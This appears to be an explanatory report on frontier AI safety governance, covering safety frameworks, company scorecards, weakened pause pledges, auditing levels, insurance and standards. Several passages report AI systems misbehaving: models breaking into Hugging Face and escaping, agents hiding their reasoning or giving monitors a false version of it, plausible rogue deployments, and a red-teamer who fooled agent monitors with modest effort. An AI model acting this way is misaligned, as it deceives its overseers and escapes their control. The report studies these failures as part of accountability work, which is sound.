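Companies publish safety frameworks partly to make that judgement easier, by setting the rules before they have test results. Under the basic rule, if a measured sign of danger passes a set level, the company must have a measured level of protection in place or stop development or release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group SaferAI, calls the sign of danger a key risk indicator and the measure of protection a key control indicator.

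Risk tolerance connects test results to decisions. It is the largest probability and severity of harm that a company says it will accept. Without a risk tolerance, a company can say that it has added protection, but not whether it has added enough.

### A complete rule for hacking ability

Suppose a company is writing a rule for a model that can break into computer networks. It decides to accept a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage, a tolerance that Stelling and colleagues give as an example. If 200 serious attackers a year would try to use the model, and each one who got its full help would have a 2% chance of doing that much damage, the company should expect four such attacks a year without safeguards. To bring the expected number down to 0.01, the safeguards must stop all but one in 400 attackers.

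By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 1,200 simulated attackers, all of whom fail, to show with 95% confidence that at most one in 400 would succeed. Few companies could pass this test, given that AISI's experts have broken every system they tested. But the company could offer the model only to vetted customers. If vetting cut the number of serious attackers from 200 to two, the safeguards would have to stop only three in four, and testers would need only about a dozen simulated attackers, all of whom fail, to show this.

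| Part of the rule | Complete version | Emptied version |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Less than a 1% chance per year of over $500 million in damage | Risk stays at an acceptable level |
| If | With good tools and $10,000 of computing per attempt, the model takes over 2 of 10 well-defended test networks unaided | The model shows severe cyber capability |
| Then | Only vetted customers get access, and safeguards stop at least three in four attackers | The company adds safeguards as appropriate |
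| Otherwise | No release, and no training of stronger models, until the safeguards pass | The company may consider a pause |
| When | Before any internal use, then every three months | Regularly |

The inputs to the complete version are guesses, and the company may have badly misjudged the number of attackers. But an outsider could at least see which guess was wrong and whether the company had followed the rule. The company cannot break the emptied version, because "severe" is not tied to any test result, "as appropriate" leaves the choice of safeguards open, and the company can meet its commitment to consider a pause by considering one briefly and then continuing.

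Two companies made the language of their frameworks vaguer during SaferAI's research. Google DeepMind's framework had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, giving twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates". xAI's February 2025 framework mostly said what the company "would" do, while its August version said what it "may" do. The August version also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

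### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones. Six other developers, including Mistral and Zhipu, had signed the Seoul commitments but not published a framework.

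Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

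The typical company could therefore triple its score without inventing anything. That may still be hard, because 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. A company with a weaker model can easily promise a great deal, since it may never have to act on the promise.

The frameworks were weakest on the following points:

- **Unknown risks.** Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on looking for kinds of risk not already on their lists, and the rest scored at most 10%. OpenAI's first framework had included a dedicated workstream for this.
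- **Risk tolerance.** Every company scored below 25%. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of it would be acceptable.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for measures against it was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
- **Independent oversight.** The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

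No company scored above 10% on numerical targets for its misuse safeguards either. This gap should be among the easier ones to close, since AISI already measures how many hours a safeguard takes to break and FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry. Aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents to learn from, and some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants proof that developers can cut the annual risk of losing control to one in 100 million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. Testing alone could not provide that proof, because under the 3/n rule it would take 300 million trials without a failure. Nuclear engineers instead measure how often individual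 pumps and valves fail and combine the results, but nobody can yet break a language model down into parts with known failure rates.

This is a good defence of the low scores for risk analysis, but not of the scores for governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without new science.

### A second group of graders

SaferAI's researchers graded only companies' documents, and actual practice may be better or worse. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Anthropic's review of its first year under its own policy found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the model's best performance (Anthropic, 2026). Other companies may do careful work that they never describe. Auditors with inside access would be needed to tell these cases apart.

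The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also assesses companies' conduct. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. The highest overall grade was a C+. Companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns keeping control of much more capable systems. Six of them failed in that area, and the best grade was a D+.

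| Company | SaferAI score | Future of Life Institute grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |

These are the five companies that both groups assessed. The groups agree on the top two but not on Google DeepMind. Its framework makes vaguer promises than Meta's, but the company did better once reviewers considered its other safety work.

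Both groups have views and ties that could bias their scores. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the institute's reviewers, including Russell, share its concerns. SaferAI's possible bias is easier to check, because it published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores. A grade for existential safety depends more on the grader, since someone who thought loss of control very unlikely could give a B on the same evidence.

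The index also partly measures how much companies disclose. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and none scored above a D-. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build their own controls. A bank can do this, but that does not stop a criminal from removing controls.

### Why companies weakened their promises to pause

The "otherwise" part of the rule is the hardest to keep. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds.

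Anthropic's change is the best documented. Anthropic wrote that its original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. The company now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

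Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the protections that the most capable models would need. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for securing model weights as "currently not possible".

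Ambiguous test results are a weak reason to give up the pause, because a rule can treat a model as having crossed the threshold whenever testers cannot rule it out. Anthropic had itself applied stricter safeguards in such cases. This approach produces false alarms, though, and a false alarm that halts training is far more disruptive than one that adds a filter.

The third reason can support either side. Under the original logic, a company that cannot build the required protection should stop. Anthropic concluded instead that it should not bind itself to stop alone, and Semafor reports that one of its executives saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a lone pause makes the world safer. A pause might not help if customers move to a less careful developer, but it might if it gives researchers time or persuades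 governments to act, which is what Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would do.

Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained its change at length. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers still thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded such promises were worthless.

Several frameworks had also weakened the pause by measuring risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework let the company consider how much risk a model added to that already posed by competitors' models. This is reasonable for one company, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But each release raises the baseline for the next company. If five companies in turn each accepted a 20%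 increase, the risk would be about 2.5 times as high.

### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

When OpenAI applied its framework to a model called Astra in August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company slowed its development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also tightened the security of its research environments and expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. The new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs.

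On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

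The threshold worked in one important respect, because OpenAI acted before it was certain. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time. OpenAI therefore decided both what protection a Critical model needed and whether Astra had it. The version of the framework that SaferAI assessed gave OpenAI's leadership the final say, including over how much risk to accept.

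Restricting release also does little to reduce risks inside the company, where the Hugging Face intrusion began. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using "Model 2", a system it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Doubts inside the companies

By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They described models that were hard or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others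 wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security work.

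Two dozen sources cannot establish how common these doubts are, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But these employees have access to models that outside graders have never seen. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher named Marks, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had given a similar account, saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

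Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. The aim was to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human involvement. The wait could get longer over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

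In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping development altogether. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he writes. He wants legislation to set limits for the whole industry.

A 14-day wait is about an eighth of the 3.6 months that METR's time horizon currently takes to double. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. He tests the idea over six generations of models and finds that the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step".

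The pause on releases is a bigger concession, and Anthropic made it nine months after dropping its promise to pause. A reader of the February policy could not have predicted it. The pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it when it chooses. A complete if-then rule would have specified in advance which safeguards had to pass which tests before releases resumed.

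## Auditing and certification: who checks the developers' claims

Even with a complete if-then rule, a company would decide for itself whether its safeguards had passed, and everyone else would have to take its word. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim that comes from checking it. Evaluation, auditing, certification and accreditation can all contribute to assurance, but they check different things and people often confuse them.

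Evaluators test a model, while auditors check an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria. Auditors may run evaluations, but they also read confidential records and question staff. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that something meets a named standard. Accreditation is the approval of the certifiers. In Britain, for example, UKAS, the national accreditation service, assesses whether a certifying firm is competent and impartial.

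### A certificate and a four-day test

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate came from Schellman, an audit firm that a US accreditation body had approved to issue it. It is evidence that Anthropic had procedures for managing AI and that a competent outsider had looked at them. But a company can have an excellent procedure for assessing risks and still assess one wrongly, so the certificate is not evidence that any particular Claude model is safe.

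Accreditation for this standard is new. UKAS was still piloting it in September 2025, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). A certificate from an unaccredited certifier may be sound, but the buyer has to judge the certifier as well as the company it certified.

An evaluator that gets a new model four days before release may discover that the model can write working attack software, which a certifier of management systems would probably never find out. But the evaluator cannot establish whether customers will get the same version, whether the company followed its own safety framework, or whether staff are already using a stronger model. It may also run out of time for its own tests, as Apollo Research in effect did with Claude Opus 4.6. METR, which has done many such evaluations, explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant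 to claim that it had audited anything.

A customer would learn something about the company's procedures from the certificate and something about the model from the test results, but it would take an auditor to establish whether anyone had applied those procedures to that model.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with contributors from more than two dozen organisations, sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors must take on trust. Some contributors have an interest in demand for such audits because they work for organisations that could carry them out, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions.

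| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, a few internal documents, some key staff | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals, test logs, decision records, staff across the company | That their samples are typical and nobody is deceiving them | $1 million or more |
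| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data, computing records and relevant staff | That the monitoring equipment and the hardware are sound | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, unannounced visits by independent teams | Very little | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. Level 2 relies on samples, so it can miss skipped checks. Suppose a company skipped its own checks on two of its last 40 releases, and the auditor examines 10 of the 40 at random. The auditor has a 56% chance of missing both.

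Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the highest level of auditing in practice in December 2025. Most outside evaluators then had the same access as ordinary users, tested models rather than companies, and worked under private contracts. METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage was one of the few exceptions, and Brundage and colleagues count it among the first level 1 audits.

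Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible because auditors would have to know that the company had shown them everything that mattered. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a small change to the software can switch off a safeguard. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would need a reliable account of what all the company's processors had done, and the tools for this are immature. Secure environments that let auditors examine a model but not copy it have worked only in pilots with small systems. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

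They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. At level 2, auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them. An honest company could still mislead its auditors if its models had misled it. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI described models that gave monitors a false version of their reasoning.

### What outsiders have checked

The most ambitious outside check so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, such as how the companies used AI agents internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR. The campaign group Secure AI Now writes in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that the companies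 had no right to approve the final report. It is still unclear from this how much say they had over which confidential evidence METR could publish.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

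Two months after METR published these findings, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. METR's warning was good, and its qualification about an active investigation mattered because OpenAI's staff missed the models' second escape. METR had no power to make the four companies act on its warning.

METR's study went beyond Brundage and colleagues' level 1 in scope, since it covered internal models and how companies used them. But it still relied on the companies' word on some points. For example, METR judged that monitoring the agents' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible.

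A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR thought models at the time would find evasion very hard. Nobody could have learned this by testing Anthropic's public products. In October 2026, METR published a similar review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which also found gaps.

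Government institutes have had more access than most private evaluators, sometimes including internal documents and models' written reasoning. Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and CAISI with finding problems that developers fixed before release. But both institutes have mostly tested models, and developers take part voluntarily.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers bring in outsiders to supply expertise they lack or extra staff during busy periods of testing. This kind of help can make a model safer, but it gives the public no independent check on the developer's claims.

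### Five weak points

An auditor with limited access can assess a system correctly but still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Developers run many models at once, and an auditor who sees only the public product could approve it without learning about an unreleased model such as Anthropic's "Model 2". The UK government found that firms withhold information to protect trade secrets, because they prioritise delivery, or because they do not realise how risky their systems are. Some also fear sharing too much, since nobody has set out what an auditor needs.

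**Independence.** METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. The investigation ran on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

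Charitable donations can pay for a few such investigations, but regular audits of a whole industry will probably need fees. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. An auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%, but there are few frontier developers. Auditors could take on other work to spread their income, or regulators could accept a higher limit.

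A better solution may be to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. In a field experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that hired auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. The researchers then had some auditors assigned at random, paid from a central pool and spot-checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A levy on AI developers could finance a similar pool, although spot checks would be harder because repeating a months-long audit takes much more work than measuring a chimney's emissions again.

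The need for access can compromise an auditor even when money does not, because a developer can refuse to work again with an evaluator that embarrasses it. In the discussion of the essay *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the group's existence. Losing them would be a greater threat to an organisation that only did pre-release testing.

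**There are too few auditors.** Independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of Britain's AI assurance market. The UK government counted more than 524 companies and about 12,500 jobs in the market as a whole, and put its economic value at £1.01 billion in 2024. It thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Expertise is another constraint, since a firm that checks recruitment software for bias may have nobody who can test whether a frontier model would sabotage its developer.

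Training is also patchy. Research for the government by the Alan Turing Institute found that there was no clear route into AI auditing and that firms mostly trained their own staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Many of the people who already understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. After Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring audits, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presented the objection that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

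Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, so they often have to use the company's own safety framework. If the framework says that the company "may consider a pause", the auditor will find that the company complied whether or not it paused. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that experts still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and agree little about which risks are most important, so better auditors alone would not solve the problem.

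**Audit findings can quickly go out of date.** If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold between one annual audit and the next. Smaller changes can matter as much. The day after an audit ends, a developer may give the model a new tool or relax a filter without changing the model itself.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions on which each conclusion depends, such as the model version and safety settings, and automatically downgrade the certificate when any condition changes. Auditors could review slow-moving matters such as governance every year and use software to monitor the product for changes. Aviation and information security already use versions of this approach, but frontier systems change far more often, and auditors have not agreed on how large a change requires another review.

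### Insurers and licensed verifiers

Audited companies often prefer a favourable report to an accurate one, but an insurer that will have to pay for an AI system's mistakes has a financial reason to want accuracy. The British industry association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that insurers are considering assurance when they decide on coverage, and that investors are asking for evidence of it. An insurer could also offer better terms to a business that builds on an audited model, which would give developers a commercial reason to have their models audited.

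This works only if businesses and insurers know who bears the risk. Some insurers are moving to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while many older policies were written without it in mind. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, whether they approve or reject them. Businesses without cover could then buy it, and insurers that do provide it could start asking about audits.

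Insurance has much the same limits as liability. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for the worst AI risks. The judgment-proof problem also gives a developer little reason to buy liability cover beyond the value of its own assets. Insurers may therefore do a lot to improve audits of business products but much less for audits of the risks that most worry METR.

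Several US states are trying to create demand for audits through independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state approves to assess AI systems. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for the idea, reported in April that Virginia had ordered a study. Connecticut's legislature then passed a voluntary pilot, according to another Fathom release. California went furthest with SB 813, which Fathom sponsored.

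An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created two standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Ordinary auditors would have checked whether a system met the minimum required by state law, while verification organisations would also have judged whether it went substantially beyond that. Technology trade associations opposed the bill. The version Governor Newsom signed is a voluntary framework, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first verification organisations. A companion law creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence, CIO Dive reports.

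A voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that expect to pass. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors once that part of its new law takes effect. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the Assure Act, a new proposal to put outside auditors inside the biggest firms.

Some developers now accept compulsory checks in principle. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would give a qualified evaluator the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk and whether the company's redactions were justified.

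### Secrecy, cost and the lessons of Enron

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or make theft easier. The worry is reasonable, but other industries have dealt with it. Companies considering a merger let small, isolated teams study each other's secrets, and accountants see financial results before investors do. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

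Secrecy limits what auditors can publish more than what they can see. For example, Anthropic showed METR evidence for its October assessment and then redacted it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, the regulator, and having the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they would not be relying on the company's word alone.

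Cost is a weak objection to auditing frontier developers. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost less than 1% of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to build a leading system. Delaying a release could cost a developer far more than the audit fee, which is one reason to audit slow-changing procedures between releases rather than right before one.

Critics also expect audits to turn into box-ticking, or auditors to end up serving the industry. Both have happened in accounting. Until 2002, American accounting firms largely regulated themselves and reviewed one another's work. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

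Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards, inspects audits and can punish firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments would share the power to appoint them.

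The PCAOB seems to have improved auditing. Some foreign governments did not let its inspectors in, which allowed Lamoreaux (2016) to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection were more willing to report that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. But in 2024 inspectors still found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits inspected, although the PCAOB deliberately chooses many risky ones. Capture also remained a danger. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and altered past work. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

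An overseer of AI auditors would face two disadvantages compared with the PCAOB. The PCAOB inherited accounting rules that the profession had developed over decades, while AI auditors still lack agreed criteria. False accounts also tend to come to light when a company runs out of money, but an auditor's mistaken approval of a developer's protections against catastrophe may go unnoticed for years. The overseer could not wait for failures to reveal bad audits, so it would have to repeat some audits itself. That would require a second team with the same access and skills as the first, in a field that already has too few qualified people.

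## Standards: why agreed methods lag behind the technology

An overseer who repeats an audit needs the criteria the first auditor used, but frontier AI has few criteria that everyone accepts. Most industries get theirs from standards, which companies can usually ignore unless a law or contract requires them to comply.

Bicycle helmets illustrate the main kinds of standard. A process standard covers how the manufacturer works, such as how it records faults and trains staff. A product standard covers the helmet itself. In Europe, for example, a dummy head inside the helmet must not decelerate at more than 250 times the acceleration of gravity in an impact. A test method specifies which dummy head to use, what to drop it on and how fast it should hit. Without the test method, the limit would ensure little about safety, because a laboratory could pass almost any helmet by dropping it from a lower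 height.

Frontier AI has several process standards, no agreed product standard and hardly any agreed test methods. A company can get a certificate for how it manages AI, as Anthropic did. But no standards body has specified how many hours of expert attack a safeguard must withstand, or how to count those hours.

### How experts write a standard

A standard usually begins as a proposal to a standards body. If enough members support it, experts from companies, universities, public bodies and campaign groups write a draft. National bodies such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) collect public comments, the experts respond to them, and the members vote. The process requires consensus, which allows some disagreement but not sustained objection from an important group on a major point, so one determined group can delay the work for a long time. A standard usually takes about three years,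 according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In the EU the average is six, and in October 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting it to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

Some European standards have legal force. Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set broad requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission explained the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard, checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on it is a harmonised standard, and regulators presume that a company following it complies with the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but must then show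 that the method meets those requirements.

### What exists

Most of the available documents tell an organisation which steps to take and leave it to decide how much risk is too much.

| Document | What it offers |
|---|---|
| ISO 31000 (2018) | General steps for managing any kind of risk |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) | Advice on including safety in standards |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Risk management for organisations that build or use AI |
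| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A management system for AI, which certifiers can check |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary US guidance, with a 2024 supplement on generative AI |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance (from 2024) | Developers' advice to one another, for example on capability thresholds |

Ziosi and colleagues point out that the AI standards from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, mainly address narrow systems and were largely written before general-purpose models became common.

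The documents also use "risk" in different senses. In ISO 31000 it means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which covers opportunities as well as setbacks such as a late product launch. In Guide 51 it means the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage the first kind of risk very well and still endanger the public. The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, and ruled it unsuitable because the two differ fundamentally in their aims and their concept of risk. BSI (2026) also notes that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, provides the compliance strategy that the Act requires.

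### "Define the intended use"

Safety standards usually start from a product's intended use. Suppose a company makes software that marks possible tumours during a colonoscopy. It can state that the software is meant to be used by trained clinicians, on adult patients, with certain cameras. Most of the safety work follows from that statement. The company knows which images to test on and that a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, and it can foresee some misuse, such as a clinic using the software on children.

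Suppose the developer of a general-purpose model has to meet the same requirement. It could write that the model is for "helping people with a wide range of tasks", which is true but gives testers nothing specific to test. It could instead list the tasks, but if the list had 1,000 entries and customers could connect any combination of 20 tools, there would be about a billion configurations. The list would still omit any uses that customers thought of later.

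The developer could instead list what the model is not for, as companies do in their usage policies. That puts hacking and weapons, the uses that matter most here, outside the intended use. Guide 51 addresses this by also covering reasonably foreseeable misuse. But Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

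Frontier developers have mostly stopped listing uses and set capability thresholds instead. This is sensible, but it loses the failure rates that other industries rely on. US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, which is a useful limit because an hour of flying is a fairly consistent unit of exposure. People may spend an hour with a general-purpose model writing a birthday poem or attacking a power grid, so a failure rate per hour would be of little use to a regulator.

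The requirement works one step down the supply chain, where, for example, a hospital that connects a model to its appointment system can say exactly what the system is for. But the hospital did not train the model and can't see how the developer tested it. Ziosi and colleagues found no standardised way to record which parts of a system depend on which others, or who is responsible where those parts connect.

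Stated purpose also has legal weight in the EU. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, whether a system performs a safety function depends on the purpose its provider has determined. This rule is clear for the tumour software, but it gives providers of general-purpose models a reason to describe their purpose vaguely.

### Late standards and later duties

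The AI Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select staff or police use in investigations. Lawmakers expected harmonised standards to be ready well before these requirements took effect in August 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards from two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC |
| April 2025 | They miss the first deadline |
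| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| October 2025 | Their boards approve a fast track, aiming for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | They publish the first standard, EN 18286, on quality management; the EU postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

Smith, who writes about AI standards, gives two main reasons for the delay. The joint committee, JTC 21, is one of the largest and most diverse in memory, which makes consensus slow. The Commission also asked it for standards in areas where no state of the art existed. More staff or shorter meetings could help a large committee work faster, but they could not produce the missing science.

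Under the fast track described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would still go out for public comment. If the response was positive, the organisations would skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. A mistake that commenters had spotted could therefore be published, although the Commission could still reject the standard. The law firm CMS reports that some of the organisations' own drafters thought the shortcut would seriously harm standardisation.

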